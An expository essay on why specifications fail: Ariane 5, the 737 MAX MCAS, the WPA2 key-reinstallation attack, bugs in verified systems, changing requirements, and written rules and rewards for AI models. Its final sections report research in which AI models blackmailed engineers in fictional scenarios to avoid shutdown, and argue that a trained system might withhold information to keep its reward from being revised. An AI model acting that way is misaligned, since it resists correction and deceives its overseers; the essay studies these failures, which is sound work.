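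The shutdown rule was wrong from the start. It relied on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults, which rarely strike two units at once. If each unit had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, both would fail only once in a million flights. But a software error that affects one unit also affects an identical unit with the same inputs, so the backup gives no protection. Ariane 4 had the same weakness but never flew a trajectory that exposed it.

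Engineers could have discovered the problem on the ground. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it. According to Lions, a test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the fault. The project also simulated many complete flights, but with specially written software in place of the real units. When investigators later fed the actual trajectory into the units' software, the software failed in the same way.

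### MCAS and an outdated safety analysis

An old safety argument can also fail because the system has changed. MCAS, a flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX, moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air was too steep. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

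The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the US Federal Aviation Administration still stated the limit as 0.6 degrees and did not account for MCAS activating again after the pilots had countered it. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

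In the formula's terms, Boeing had changed S, but the argument it gave the regulator was still about the old S. Repeating the analysis with the 2.5-degree limit would have shown the difference.

Boeing also assumed from the start that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation, but did not test this under realistic conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the sensor failure that might cause the activation. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and other alerts that the same failure would set off.

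### The proof and the attack on WPA2

For WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, neither the system nor its surroundings had to change. A device joins a network by exchanging four messages with the access point, in what is called the four-way handshake. Each side contributes a random number, and both combine the two numbers with a shared secret, such as one based on the Wi-Fi password, to calculate a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof that the protocol is correct, which holds for a variety of ways of recovering from failures. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) recounts that researchers had also proved the encryption secure, and that for over a decade nobody found an attack apart from guessing passwords.

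The encryption is secure only if a device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. In simplified form, the key and packet number determine a string of bits k, and the device encrypts a message m as c = m ⊕ k. The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the result is 1 where the two inputs differ and 0 where they agree. If two messages use the same k, then

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

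The secret k cancels out, so an attacker who knows m₁ can calculate m₂. Suppose the attacker knows that m₁ is 1010 and sees the encrypted messages 1100 and 0101. Combining 1010 with 1100 gives k = 0110, and combining k with 0101 gives m₂ = 0011.

The attack makes a device repeat its packet numbers. After receiving the third message of the handshake, the device installs the key, sets its packet number to 0 and confirms with the fourth message. An attacker blocks this confirmation. Because the access point receives no confirmation, it sends the third message again, and the device reinstalls the same key and resets its packet number to 0. The next packets use the same values of k as earlier ones.

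The attacker never learns the key and cannot forge the handshake messages, so the properties proved for the handshake still hold. But the proof did not model when a device installs the key. The encryption's security depended on an assumption that the handshake was supposed to satisfy, and nobody had proved that the handshake satisfied it.

This assumption was false from the start, because access points could always resend the third message. A tester could have found the problem by sending that message twice and watching the packet number. Even without an attacker, background noise could trigger the fault by destroying the confirmation. One of the attack's discoverers first suspected the fault when he was rereading part of the OpenBSD operating system's code and wondered what would happen if it called the key-installing function twice.

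Repairing the protocol was also difficult. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) reports that the discoverers supported their first countermeasures only with informal arguments. In 2018 they found new attacks that bypassed both their own proposal and the slightly different one the standards body had adopted.

Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. Earlier models usually assumed that an attacker could break the encryption only by knowing the key. The new model also lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers, and it includes features that seem irrelevant to security, such as a power-saving sleep mode. Without countermeasures, the known attacks succeed in the model. The researchers proved that with certain later countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the handshake still authenticates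 both sides. Reproducing the attacks is good evidence that the model includes the mechanism that the 2005 proof left out, but it doesn't rule out other omissions.

### Bugs in three verified systems

These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often verified software fails. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked more systematically for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof of correctness.

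The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. They found none in the protocols that coordinate the computers, although they spent more than eight months looking.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the surroundings:

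| Assumption | Event that broke it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One read from the network returns a whole request | Only part of a request had arrived | A Verdi server crashed |
| The network delivers each update once | The network duplicated a packet | Chapar overwrote new data with old data |
| The disk saves a log entry completely or not at all | A server crashed while writing | A Verdi server crashed each time it tried to recover |
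| If a saved snapshot won't open, it does not exist | The operating system returned a temporary error | Verdi ignored the saved data |
| A packet can be any size | A computer fell about 2,500 requests behind | A Verdi server stopped answering clients |
| The program has enough stack memory | A computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind | A Verdi server crashed |

Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as their proof assumes. They were right about the proof, but Chapar sent updates by UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. The proof's assumptions were therefore wrong from the start for any ordinary network, even if they held during a quiet test. Deliberately dropping and duplicating packets would have shown this. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit, PK, that does so and also simulates disk and operating-system errors.

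PK detected 13 of the 16 bugs. That figure probably overstates how well it would do on new bugs, because the researchers developed it from the ones they had already found. PK missed the stack-memory bug, which came from an assumption about a resource that the proofs did not mention.

The other faults could have let bad programs pass. Changing seven lines of IronFleet's code switched off its protection against carrying out a request twice, but the altered program still passed verification. The developers did not consider this a bug, because they had a different understanding of what the specification should guarantee. A check in a Chapar client was vacuous because it tested a condition that the program had just established. If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could also report that any program had passed, even one asserting that false was true. The release included incompatible libraries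 that made the prover crash.

Verification still seems to have helped a great deal. Developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs within a year, with at least one in each system. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly. Their explanation of how verification helps is still plausible. A bug in verified code escapes only if a matching mistake in the specification or verifier hides it, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a failure.

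### Smith's and Fetzer's arguments

Brian Cantwell Smith argues in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that such failures reflect a general limit on proof. He begins with an incident on 5 October 1960, when the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would probably not have revealed the problem, because the designers had not considered the moon.

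Smith argues that to write a program, people first form a model of the part of the world it will deal with. The model must leave things out, since nobody could reason about every detail. The program and its specification both use the model's terms, and a proof shows that they agree, so Smith wants to call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. But the computer acts in the world, including the parts that the model omits. Smith writes that we have no theory of how a model relates to the world, so a proof cannot guarantee that the model is adequate.

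Adding detail to the model helps, but Smith's refrigerator example shows why the work has no obvious end. Suppose a buyer specifies an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius. A refrigerator can violate this when somebody unplugs it, turns it upside down or puts a running toaster inside. People normally rely on common sense to exclude such cases, and no contract lists them all.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument about the computer itself in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A mathematician can prove facts about an algorithm or an abstract machine, but a running program causes physical events in a real machine, and only observation can support the claim that the real machine will behave like the abstract one. Fetzer's argument therefore applies even to a sorting program, whose requirement concerns only lists. Verdi's stack overflow, for example,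 occurred in code generated from a verified program, because a real computer has limited memory.

In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) replies that almost everyone in software engineering already accepts that a correctness proof cannot guarantee what people intended. He thinks Smith goes too far in concluding that verification can never show that a system does what people want. Some requirements, such as calculating the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, are purely mathematical, so they require no model of the outside world that could be wrong. For hardware, Ladkin suggests proving "either the hardware has failed or P", where P is the desired behaviour. If P fails, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. Similarly, a specification can state what the system will do if its operators follow their instructions.

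Ladkin also argues that a model is useful only if people can compare it with what it represents. If they can observe the world well enough to do that, they may be able to describe it directly in the specification.

Ladkin is right that Smith's argument does not make every proof about a real system worthless. A conditional guarantee is useful when there is good evidence that its conditions hold. But being able to observe the world doesn't tell designers what to look for, and the designers of the warning system left out the moon even though they could all see it.

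### Listing, testing and monitoring assumptions

The practical reply to Smith and Fetzer is to list the assumptions, test them before relying on the system, and monitor them while it runs. Lions concluded that stating the reference unit's operating limits would have revealed their conflict with Ariane's new trajectory, and recommended making such restrictions explicit to reviewers.

Testing helps only if it includes something from outside the designers' model. Smith points out that a simulation based on the same model as the program cannot show whether the model fits the world. The Ariane simulations had this weakness because they replaced the real units with specially written software. Lions therefore recommended testing with realistic input data and as much real equipment as possible.

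Runtime monitoring can catch changes that happen after testing. Divide the environment assumptions W into M, which a monitor checks, and U, which it doesn't. The original argument was M, U, S ⊢ R. If the system raises an alarm A whenever M is false, the argument becomes:

U, S ⊢ R or A

The specification S must now include the monitor, and U must include the assumption that the monitor's sensors work. People no longer have to trust M, because either the requirement holds or they get an alarm. This resembles Ladkin's "either the hardware has failed or P", except that the system also reports the failure.

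The zoo turnstile's computer could monitor the interval between pushes and report a worn mechanism if two came less than 760 milliseconds apart. It could then start locking the barrier sooner, but the first short interval may already have let someone in free. The computer also cannot monitor how long a visitor takes to enter after a push, because it receives no signal when someone enters.

An alarm is useful only if the system has a safe response. Ariane's reference units detected their error, but the response engineers had specified destroyed the rocket. Lions suggested that the units could have continued to send their best estimates. The redesigned MCAS is a better example. It compares the aircraft's two angle sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This works because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, whereas a rocket needs orientation data to fly. The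 comparison would still miss a fault that affected both sensors equally.

Monitoring therefore answers Fetzer's and Smith's arguments only for assumptions that someone has listed, that the system can observe, and whose failure leaves time to respond. All other assumptions stay in U, including those nobody has thought of. A monitor for known sources of false radar signals would have missed the moon unless the designers had listed it.

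Checking the requirement directly can catch some of these unknown failures. If a zoo counts its visitors by camera and compares the total with the coins at closing time, it will notice unpaid entries whatever their cause, although too late to prevent them. At Thule, officers had reasons unrelated to radar to doubt the alarm: international tensions were low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. They could use this information because they had time to discuss it. Smith therefore suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow down weapons systems.

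## When the goal changes and the specification does not

The engineers of Ariane 5 always wanted the rocket to reach orbit, but an assumption about its trajectory was wrong. A specification can also fail when every assumption behind it is true. In the formula W, S ⊢ R, W may still describe the surroundings, the program may still satisfy S, and the requirement R may still hold, but people no longer want R, or never did.

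### Three cases that look alike from outside

Suppose a medical clinic buys a program for booking appointments. The tests check that patients can book any open time, that no doctor has two patients at once, and that a cancelled appointment disappears from the doctor's calendar. The program passes every test on delivery and keeps passing them. The clinic may still become unhappy with it for any of these reasons:

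- **People want something new.** In its second year the clinic starts offering video appointments, but the program can only book visits in person.
- **People discover what they had wanted all along.** After the first week, the clinic sees that patients have chosen times scattered across the day, which leaves doctors with ten-minute gaps too short to use. Nobody ever wanted such a timetable, but nobody had pictured it either.
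- **Different people wanted different things.** When a patient cancels, the program offers the time to someone else. The receptionists had assumed it would, while the doctors had assumed they could use the time for paperwork. Both groups approved the test, which only checks that the cancelled appointment disappears.

One can tell these cases apart by asking whether people would have accepted the program's behaviour if they had seen it when they approved the tests. The clinic would have accepted a program without video appointments but rejected the scattered timetable. The receptionists would have accepted the rule for cancelled times, but the doctors would have refused it.

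The remedy depends on the answer. The clinic needs a new clause for the wish that arose later, because no review at the start could have found it. A trial timetable could have exposed the short gaps before anyone approved the tests. Neither a new clause nor a trial timetable helps with the cancelled appointments, because somebody has to choose between the receptionists and the doctors, just as somebody has to choose between the two readings of the Navier–Stokes prize problem.

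Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues (2008), in *Requirements Change*, distinguish between changes in what users need, in what they think they need, and in the requirements document. Developers fully control only the document, and needs can change without anyone noticing.

### Lehman's law of continuing change

In 1980 Meir Lehman divided programs into three types, which *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarises. A formal specification completely defines what an S-type program, such as a sorting routine, should do. A P-type program solves a problem that can be stated precisely, but its solution has to approximate the real world, as in weather forecasting. An E-type program, such as the clinic's booking program, mechanises a human activity and becomes part of the world in which that activity takes place.

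For an S-type program, the specification is the goal, so a program proven to satisfy it is correct. Someone who wants a different result is asking for a different program. For an E-type program, the specification only records what people wanted from the activity when they wrote it.

Under Lehman's law of continuing change, a program that reflects some reality outside itself "undergoes continual change or becomes progressively less useful" as people use it, until replacing it is cheaper. This is the 1980 version, which *Laws of Software Evolution* (2021) reproduces. Lehman's 1996 version, in notes also called *Laws of Software Evolution*, applies only to E-type programs.

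One reason to expect this is that a program changes the activity it serves. Once patients can book at midnight, more of them may book for the next morning, and the clinic may want to limit these bookings, which it never needed to do when patients had to telephone. The law is a generalisation from experience, though, and gives no rate of change.

### How often requirements change

Davis and colleagues cite estimates, published in 1995 and 1996, that between 20% and 53% of a project's original requirements change before it is finished. They also cite reports that projects ran late or over budget when requirements changed by more than 0.5% to 1% per month.

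Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004), in *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, followed one release of a large commercial product, which took about 180 developers 16 months. They calculated the rate of change in each period by dividing the number of requirements added, deleted or modified by the total. The rate was 6.9% in April 2002, peaked at 16.9% in May, when reviewers were finishing the specification, and fell to 0.7% by October. The overall rate was 6%, which they considered tolerable. If the number of requirements stayed roughly constant, the monthly rates add up to about 41 changes per 100 requirements, counting repeated changes to the same one.

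The main causes were changes in the market, developers' better understanding of the product, and company policy. The first resembles the clinic's wish for video appointments, and the second its discovery about the timetable. Some recorded changes did not affect the goal, because most modifications only reworded a requirement to make it clearer.

All these figures measure edits to documents, not changes in what people want. A project that refused every edit would have a rate of zero, however much its users' needs had changed. The decline after May could mean that needs had settled or that changes had become too expensive to request. The studies are also more than 20 years old, and Nurmuliani and colleagues examined a single project at one company.

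Davis and colleagues argue that suppressing changes can make a project look successful, because it finishes on time, within budget and with few recorded defects, even though the software fails to meet its users' needs. They offer no measurements of this, and their graphs have no scales. Still, their argument gives a reason not to assume that a low rate of change is a good sign.

Many organisations do not look for requirements that have gone out of date. *Obsolete Software Requirements*, by Wnuk, Gorschek and Zahda, reports a 2011 survey of 219 practitioners. Of the 196 who considered obsolete requirements at least somewhat serious, 77% had no process, method or tool for handling them.

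### A hundred clauses after a year

Suppose a specification has 100 clauses that nobody updates, and each clause independently has a 1% chance per month of no longer matching what people want. The chance that a given clause still matches after a year is 0.99¹², or about 0.886, so about 11 of the 100 should be out of date. The chance that all 100 still match is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 173,000.

| Months | Expected number of clauses out of date | Chance that none is out of date |
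|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 5.9 | 0.24% |
| 12 | 11.4 | 0.0006% |

The automated check stays green all year, because neither the program nor the clauses have changed.

The tiny probability in the last row depends heavily on the assumption that clauses go out of date independently. In practice, one event often affects several clauses. When the clinic introduces video appointments, its rules about rooms, reminders and arrival times may all go out of date at once. Suppose the 100 clauses form ten groups of ten, and each group has a 1% chance per month of going out of date as a whole. The expected number of outdated clauses after a year is still 11.4, but the chance that there are none rises to 0.99¹²⁰, or 30%. If all 100 clauses went out of date together, there would be an 89% chance that none was outdated and an 11% chance that all of them were. Someone who finds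 one outdated clause should therefore check the related ones.

The calculation also leaves out clauses that nobody has written. Nurmuliani and colleagues classified 37 requests that each made one type of change, and 21 of those requests added a requirement. Every existing clause can still be right while the specification lacks one that people now want.

Outdated clauses may do more harm when AI systems write code directly from specifications. *The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) points out that old documents used to sit beside code that showed what the system really did. If developers generate the code from the specification, an outdated clause goes straight into the new program. The paper argues that this is a risk but does not measure it.

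### Criteria that change during grading

People sometimes revise a specification within minutes of starting to use it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine people with experience building language-model products write automated checks for a model's answers. In the standard task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

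A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which participants could edit, and then generated several possible checks for each one. Meanwhile, participants marked sample answers as good or bad. EvalGen selected the checks that best matched their marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require this of only most entities. Another participant said of a different rule, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

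That rule, which was about hashtags, also hid a disagreement. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the answers. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want the model to extract Nike at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check, which only looked for the # character, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant had worked out the stricter reading only after grading several answers.

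The proper-noun rule is harder to classify. The two participants may have discovered that their original rule was stricter than they needed, in which case freezing it at the start would have preserved a mistake. But they may instead have lowered their standards to suit what the model produced, and a frozen rule would have protected the evaluation from that.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the answers they saw. But the sessions were short, the sample was small, and nobody tracked the participants during real deployment, so the study cannot show how long criteria keep changing.

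Later work finds similar changes without establishing their cause. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), some users made their criteria more specific as they evaluated answers, while others made them broader. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that both domain experts and lay users adapted their criteria after seeing outputs, but leaves open whether this was genuine drift or a reaction to those particular outputs. It describes the change as more worrying in experts, who had already set criteria based on their knowledge. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool for deriving scoring criteria from examples, but says the final rules must also cover every input.

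An experiment could help show whether evaluators discover their criteria or form them in reaction to the outputs they see. Evaluators would first see different samples of outputs, then all grade the same new set. If their criteria converged, they would probably have discovered something they shared. If the criteria still depended on which sample each person had seen, the outputs would have shaped what people asked for.

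### Coding agents and changing requirements

Some benchmarks for coding agents now include requirements that arrive during the work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 tasks in which a user starts with a rough request and refines it after trying the software. Of the 147 groups of later requirements in these tasks, 85 (58%) depend on information or discoveries that were not available earlier. The researchers designed the tasks around public requests to software projects, so this percentage describes their benchmark rather than users in general.

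Twelve models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the final requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. The final requirements and tests were the same each time. A complete and correct specification therefore did not guarantee success, though agents in the staged versions also had more turns to work in.

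An agent that takes over a project midway has to work out which earlier requirements still apply. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ReqMemBench, a benchmark built from the message histories of 44 projects that produced software, documents or circuit boards. For 37 requests from seven of these projects, an agent received the earlier messages, the new request and the project files. A request counted as fully delivered if the project still built, the requested change worked, and the older requirements under test still held.

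Six combinations of model and coding tool, using models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each attempted all 37 requests. They delivered fully in 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%). Removing unrelated messages cut the average history from 187 messages to 9, but the rate of full delivery fell to 2.70%.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked the models to write down the current requirements after each new request. For 312 requests with enough information to proceed, none of the six combinations produced a single completely correct answer. The standard was strict, since one wrong detail made an answer incorrect, but some errors were serious. When a client asked to move a battery connector to the back of a circuit board, Opus 5.5 first recorded the existing layout requirements, including eight mounting holes, and then left them out of the updated version even though the client had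 not withdrawn them.

When Wang and colleagues gave agents the correct updated requirements, the agents still failed to fully deliver the requested change in most attempts. Full delivery rose only to 8.11%, or 18 of 222 attempts, which suggests that working out the current requirements was not the only serious obstacle on these tasks.

The results of the separate checks also show that passing the old requirements can mean little. With the correct requirements, 96% of attempts passed the build check and 91% passed the check on older requirements, but only 9% passed the test of the new request. Wang and colleagues take the high rates as a sign that agents can recognise what should stay the same. But every project passed the first two checks before the agent started, so an agent that changed nothing would score 100% on both and 0% on the new request, which are the scores Claude Sonnet 5 received.

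Tests that are too strict, like some in SWE-bench, may explain some of the failures. Wang and colleagues confirmed that each project failed the new request's test before the agent began work, but this does not show that every correct change would pass. The 8.11% comes from only 37 requests in seven projects, so it is better evidence that correct requirements are not enough than of how often agents fail in general.

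### Goals that hardly move

One objection is that some goals barely change. A sorted list is still a list in order, 7 × 8 is still 56, and decrypting an encrypted message should still return the original. A contract for such a function can stay frozen for decades, and a proof that a program meets it keeps its value. The attack on WPA2 doesn't contradict this, since people wanted the same secrecy before and after it.

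Respondents to the survey by Wnuk and colleagues rated requirements from standards, laws and regulations as the least likely to become obsolete, and incorrect or misunderstood requirements as the most likely. These ratings are opinions rather than measured lifetimes, but they suggest that a specification can last longer when an outside body controls the goal and changes it slowly.

The objection holds for S-type functions, but most of them serve a larger program whose goals do change. Even the order in a sorted list can be a human choice. Until 1994, Spanish dictionaries treated "ch" as a separate letter after "c", so "chico" came after "cuna". The Spanish language academies then decided to alphabetise "ch" as "c" followed by "h", which put "chico" before "cine". A proof that a program sorts words by the old rule remained valid, but the program's output was no longer in the order dictionary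 publishers wanted. A sorting routine that takes the rule as an input would not have needed changing, but somebody would still have had to supply the new rule.

Stable clauses make a large difference to the calculation. Suppose 90 of the 100 clauses never go out of date and the other ten keep their independent 1% monthly chance. After a year, only about one clause should be out of date instead of 11. The chance that none is out of date rises from 1 in 173,000 to 30%, but that still leaves a 70% chance that a program that passes the check satisfies at least one clause people no longer want.

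## Fixed objectives and written rules for AI models

The developers of a general AI model must specify what they want from a system that people will use for almost anything, including tasks nobody foresaw. They do this partly through a reward. A grader scores the model's behaviour during training, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also write a document in ordinary language that describes how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The constitution is about 20,000 words long (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, *Scaling Laws*, 2026). Anthropic uses it in supervised learning, where a model imitates example answers, and in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores.

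A document affects a model only through training material. Developers use the document to produce example answers and to instruct graders, which are often AI models. Anthropic warns in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution's ideals.

### One rule from document to behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec has a section called "Avoid regulated advice", presumably meant to keep people from treating a chatbot as a licensed professional. The title alone does not make clear whether explaining how banks assess loans counts as advice.

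In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave three AI models the whole Model Spec and asked them to judge answers against it. One user had asked, for educational purposes, how a bank's formula for approving loans works. The answer explained that banks keep their formulas confidential and gave a simplified example. Claude Sonnet 4 judged this compliant, partly because it was educational. OpenAI's o3 judged it a violation because it had no disclaimer and didn't recommend a qualified adviser.

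Zhang and colleagues used these graders only to assess finished models. If a developer used one in training, the model would learn only from the grader's score, not its reasons. With o3 as the grader, the model could raise its score by attaching a stock disclaimer to anything about money. It might then give careless advice about somebody's savings and still pass because it included the disclaimer. With Sonnet as the grader, it might learn that calling an answer educational is enough to pass.

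Meaning can be lost when somebody writes the rule, when a grader interprets it, when the grader's verdict is converted to a number, and when the trained model is given a case unlike any in its training.

The graders disagreed on many answers besides the loan example. Across 5,000 answers, Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. On average, two graders agreed on about 72% of answers. Two graders who each flagged 40% of answers at random would agree on 52% (0.4² + 0.6²), so the models' agreement was only about 42% of the way from chance to perfect, or (72 − 52)/(100 − 52). Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights. Two developers could therefore adopt the same document and still reward different behaviour.

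### Contradictions and gaps in the Model Spec

Zhang and colleagues looked for weak points in the rules by pairing values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models express in real conversations. They had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%. The researchers put more than 410,000 such requests to twelve models from four developers. They then scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and used the spread of the scores to measure how much the models disagreed.

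Models trained on the same document should disagree most where it gives the least guidance. Zhang and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models, using the Model Spec because it was then the only detailed document of its kind in public. The three graders decided by majority vote whether each answer complied:

| Requests | At least one of five answers flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
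| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five quite different answers all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts between the instruction to assume that users have good intentions and the restrictions on dangerous information. When a request has a possible research use, a model can break one rule by answering and the other by refusing.

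They also found gaps in the Model Spec, which was too weak to separate a helpful refusal from a useless one. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the graders passed all the responses.

The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so these percentages do not show how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use. Even in the last row of the table, at least one answer passed for about 95% of requests. The results also depend heavily on the grading. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five answers failed for 9.7% by majority vote, but for 49.4% if one grader's objection was enough.

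A shared failure can also come from training rather than from the text. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between factual accuracy and the rule that no topic is off limits. But they cite an example in the Model Spec in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. If that example applies to vaccines, the models should have written the essay, and their refusal was a failure to follow the text.

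### Training on cases and training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to remove this behaviour. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

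Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because the test becomes worse at detecting a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

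A different kind of training data generalised better. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafted an answer, reread it alongside the relevant section, and revised it to fit. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice matched the test result from about 85 million tokens of dilemmas. It also gave the best overall result in the audit. The final revision mattered most, and without it the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

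Advice and dilemmas also differ in setting, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasons. The fall from 15% to 3% is better evidence of that effect, since both sets of transcripts showed good behaviour in similar dilemmas and differed mainly in how much the assistant reasoned about ethics. But the fall was measured on the test that the dilemmas resembled, so it does not show that reasons alone improve behaviour elsewhere.

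Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show why such documents may help. They found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first learned about different specifications. Examples of good behaviour fit more than one set of values, and the documents influence which set a model learns from those examples.

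A grader can also miss the intent of the rules. Kutasov and colleagues selected the dilemma transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used to score answers in training, and got worse results than with a simple check for good behaviour. They think the preference model was poor at judging what was appropriate in these situations. They list keeping rewards consistent with the constitution as one of the unsolved problems. Relying on Claude alone to interpret the constitution is also risky, because any misreading of a section would go straight into the training data.

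### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Better documents and graders can fill some gaps, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that gaps are largely unavoidable. They compare a reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would state what each side owes in every situation, but economists and lawyers have long recognised that people can rarely write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out that the seller need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

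People leave gaps in contracts because they cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and a court could not verify some of the conditions. Similarly, reward designers overlook side effects, have limited time, and value some things that current methods cannot teach a system. Some gaps are deliberate. Parties who expect to know more later may plan to renegotiate, just as developers may plan to revise a reward.

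Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms, so a contract for peas doesn't need an exception for rotten ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can also use law and custom to fill gaps. A document that explains the reasons for its rules may help, because a model can use those reasons when no rule applies.

The comparison with a human contractor is weaker in one respect, because a contractor has separate interests, whereas an AI system's designer chooses its goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict can still arise once a system has been trained on an imperfect reward. If the system predicts that people will rewrite the reward, it may withhold information to preserve the old one. Developers who rely on revising the reward later therefore need a system that does not obstruct the change.

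### Treating the written reward as evidence

If every written reward is incomplete, a system might do better not to take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice, thinking only of lawns and dirt paths, rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes to lava, which the reward does not mention, and may drive straight in if it takes the reward literally.

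The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let M be that environment, v the reward the designer wrote, and w a guess at the reward the designer really wants. Both v and w are lists of weights, one for each feature, such as a square of grass or of lava. Let φ(v) be the average amount of each feature the robot encounters when it optimises v in M. If w is the true reward, that behaviour is worth w·φ(v), and the probability that the designer writes v is:

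P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(v′))

The sum covers every reward v′ that the designer could have written, and a higher β means a designer who chooses better. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each guess after the robot has seen v:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) × P(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot gave to w beforehand.

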